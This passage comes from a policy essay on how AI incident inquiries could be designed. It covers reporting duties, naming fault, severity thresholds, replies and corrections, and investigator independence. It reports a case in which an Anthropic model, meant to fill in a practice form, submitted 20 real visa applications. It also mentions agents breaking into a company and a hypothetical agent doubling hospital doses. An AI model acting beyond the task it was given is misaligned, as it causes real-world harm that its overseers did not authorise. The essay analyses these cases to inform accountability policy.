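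Suppose a precaution costs £1 million and removes a 1% chance of an incident. On average, it saves the developer £0.6 million under the first set of rules, £0.5 million under the second and £1.25 million under the third. The precaution pays for itself only under the third set.

Much therefore depends on whether a legal duty can keep q high. Dixon and Frase found an encouraging comparison in American hospitals. Between 1998 and 2003, New York's mandatory system recorded 11,028 adverse events, while a national voluntary scheme collected 176 from the state over a similar period. The gap probably exaggerates the effect of the duty, because the two systems did not cover exactly the same events. Reports of crashes involving automated driving also rose sharply after NHTSA made reporting compulsory in 2021, but more such cars were on the road by then.

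A duty to report does not help with incidents a company has missed. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents. Companies can also be slow. Hoefer recounts that an Anthropic model meant to fill in a practice copy of a US government form found the real one online and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August 2026. Anthropic itself reported the episode to the government and disclosed it publicly in October. Justin Philip Flores, commenting on Accascina's article, noted that air traffic controllers can see an aircraft whether or not its pilot files a report. Nobody outside an AI company can observe its models in a comparable way.

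The sum also leaves out the value of knowing what went wrong. In the table, mandatory reporting with naming produces the largest penalty, but ten fewer incidents come to light than under the first set of rules. Other developers might have learned from each of those ten. New York State used data from its mandatory system to write protocols against operating on the wrong patient or body part, and such errors fell from 25 in 2002 to 17 in 2003. One year's figures are weak evidence that the protocols worked, but the state could not have written them without reports of the errors.

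Mistaken findings are unjust, and they also weaken deterrence. Suppose that, under the third set of rules, a panel always faults careless developers but also wrongly faults one careful developer in five after an accident that nobody could have prevented. A careful developer then expects to lose £25 million (a fifth of £125 million), so being careful saves it £100 million instead of £125 million. The saving is smaller still if companies that are cleared also lose money, which seems likely because NuCoal's shares lost most of their value before ICAC reported.

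Finally, R varies between incidents and may be close to zero when the victims are outsiders. The sum also leaves out the interests of the families, who may want an answer whether or not it deters anyone.

### Whom to name, and after what

Under any design, a legislature has to decide whether inquiry reports will name individuals. A report can reserve names for people whose own conduct requires it and describe everyone else by role ("a release manager cancelled the tests"). Anyone named should get their own warning letter, because the company's lawyers may be willing to let an employee take the blame.

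It also has to decide how serious an incident must be. An early version of New York's RAISE Act set the threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, according to Sidhu and colleagues. The hospital deaths would have been far below that. Under the European Union's AI Act, one death is enough. The U.S. Senate's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (2026), a bill from Senator Mark Warner, is much broader and covers any event that "materially increases" the risk that an AI system will endanger life, health, property or the environment.

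A single threshold for both investigating and finding fault works badly. If it is low, a company may face public criticism over a near miss that it reported voluntarily. If it is high, nobody investigates until many people have died. An inquiry could avoid both problems by examining any incident that caused or nearly caused serious harm, but publishing findings of fault only if somebody suffered serious harm or the company concealed what happened. Company safety teams could handle the smaller cases, as they do in other industries. *Robot Accident Investigation* (2020) notes that these local investigations often take days or weeks rather than months or years.

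Sidhu and colleagues also raise the problem of how to count harm that one model causes across many deployments. Suppose the agent had served 41 hospitals and doubled one patient's dose in each. No hospital would have seen a pattern, and most would have had only one minor incident to report. The threshold should therefore apply to the total harm caused by one fault, which usually only the developer can add up.

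### Replies, corrections and cuts

A warning letter lets the developer answer before publication, but readers never see the answer. Aviation rules already let a country that disagrees with a draft report have its comments attached to the final version. An AI inquiry could go a little further and print a short reply from the developer beside each finding of fault. If the developer wrote that a second team had run the dosing tests and stored the results elsewhere, the panel could explain below the reply why it did not accept this. Readers could also see when a developer had no specific answer to a finding.

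The right to reply should not become a veto over publication. Accascina would let the organisation involved correct errors and point out concrete risks, but would not let it alone decide whether publication is safe. Warner's bill would set up a public database of AI incidents and require officials to consult the developer before publishing information about a safety incident. It gives the deployer no such right. In the hospital case, the developer could therefore comment on an entry that partly blamed the pharmacists before it was published, while the hospitals might first read it in the database.

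An inquiry will still make errors, and courts mostly check whether it was fair, so it needs its own way to correct them. The NTSB accepts petitions with new evidence, and an AI body could do the same. It should also have people who did not work on the original report decide each petition, and put any correction at the top of the report itself, where anyone who follows an old link will find it. A temporary panel would have to hand this job to a permanent office before closing.

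Some details are too dangerous to publish, such as the exact steps by which agents broke into a company whose customers haven't yet fixed the same flaw. But developers also ask for cuts to protect trade secrets, and they can cite security to hide embarrassing facts. Accascina suggests that exceptions to publication be narrow, documented, open to review and limited in time. In the hospital case almost nothing would qualify, because nobody could exploit a fault in counting doses to attack anyone. In the Hugging Face case the inquiry could withhold the method of attack until the flaw was fixed, and still publish who had approved the restart of the tests.

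### Independence from developers and government

Investigators who depend on a developer for access will find it hard to criticise that developer. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed placing independent evaluators inside AI companies, with an employee's access and a right to publish, according to *The Law of Stop* (2026). These evaluators could see far more than METR and Redwood's reviewers did. But the arrangement would be voluntary and contractual, so a company that disliked what they published could presumably end it.

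An inquiry that excluded everyone from the industry would be short of expertise. Warner's bill would put experts from AI companies on a federal board that develops tests for dangerous capabilities. Board members would have to publicly disclose their financial and employment ties and stay out of votes that would directly benefit them or their employers. An investigating body could adopt the same rules, although experts from a developer's rivals would also have an interest in the result.

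Governments have conflicts of interest too, because they buy AI systems and want their own companies to succeed. According to Hoefer, the White House's AI task force has said that developers must disclose incidents immediately, and has put Emil Michael, an Under Secretary of War, in charge of designing the process. The Department of War uses AI, so some of the incidents may involve its own use.

In the United States, investigators may also be difficult to protect from dismissal. The government dismissed every member of the Cyber Safety Review Board in 2025. In *The AI Regulatory Commission* (2026), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein says he wants a federal AI commission and would in principle prefer an independent one, but he thinks recent Supreme Court decisions make it unlikely that Congress can still create an independent commission. He suggests that the president could publicly promise not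 to remove members without good cause, but admits that nobody could enforce the promise. An investigation board would have less power than a regulator, but judges might well treat it the same way.

### What existing proposals leave open about fault

The most developed early proposal was a March 2024 report by Dixon and Frase, published by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. They recommended mandatory, voluntary and public reporting of AI incidents, and an agency to investigate the significant ones. In CSET's summary, an independent board "should investigate the root cause and provide evidence-based safety recommendations". The NTSB has the same role, and the recommendation does not mention fault.

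Dixon and Frase also wanted incidents reported to an outside body to promote "transparency and accountability". These aims could conflict in the hospital case. The root cause may be that managers released the update knowing that nobody had tested it, and a board that reported this would have to decide whether it was explaining the deaths or accusing the managers. Dixon and Frase do not explain how a board should decide this, and neither do Arnold and Llerena in their later proposal.

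In a guide from the Aspen Policy Academy, Michelle Sipics designed an investigation process for Utah's AI office, which exempts some companies from rules while it monitors how their products work. According to StateScoop's *Should states treat AI incidents like aviation accidents, and investigate?*, Sipics based the process on aviation and health care, and it emphasises root causes and prevention rather than enforcement. Companies in the programme would sign a pledge to publish the findings. Utah could ask for this because it offers them exemptions in return, but a developer outside the programme would have no such incentive to sign.

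Warner's bill leaves unclear whether its incident database could name developers. Officials at the National Institute of Standards and Technology would identify the causes of each incident they consider for the database, and make sure that each description "sufficiently anonymizes those affected" unless they consent to being named. If "those affected" means only the patients, the database could name the developer without blaming it. If it also includes a developer whose product failed, the database would be closer to NASA's anonymous one. The bill lists the AI system, its deployment and the way people operate it as causes, and officials would have to decide whether a test that the developer skipped before release fits any of them.

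Some proposals give investigators more power over companies but give the public less information. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) would let a government agency demand whatever it needed to find the root cause, then require the developer to change its security and safety measures. The agency would not have to announce its recommendations. That could work well for a stolen model or a flaw that enemies might exploit. It would work poorly for the hospital deaths, because the developer might fix the fault without the families ever learning what it was.

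The European Union's AI Act leaves the investigation to the provider and, as *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) points out, does not specifically require providers of AI systems to report the result. Kara's brief for GovAI recommends independent investigations, and also requiring developers to write plans to fix what failed, with someone checking that they carry them out. Such plans would hold a company to account for its repairs without requiring anyone to rule on its past conduct, but they would not tell victims' families whether the deaths were avoidable.

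Other American bills would mainly help whoever investigates. The Kill Switch Act would require companies to report incidents and preserve forensic records, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026). The AI Incident Reporting Act, from Representative Nathaniel Moran of Texas, would have high-risk incidents reported to the federal government, according to PYMNTS. The bipartisan bill for a cyber and AI review board, which DiMolfetta reported on in November, could come closer to finding fault if the new board followed the example of the one that condemned Microsoft's security culture. That board could not compel evidence, and a successor with subpoena power would need clearer instructions from Congress on how far its criticism could go.
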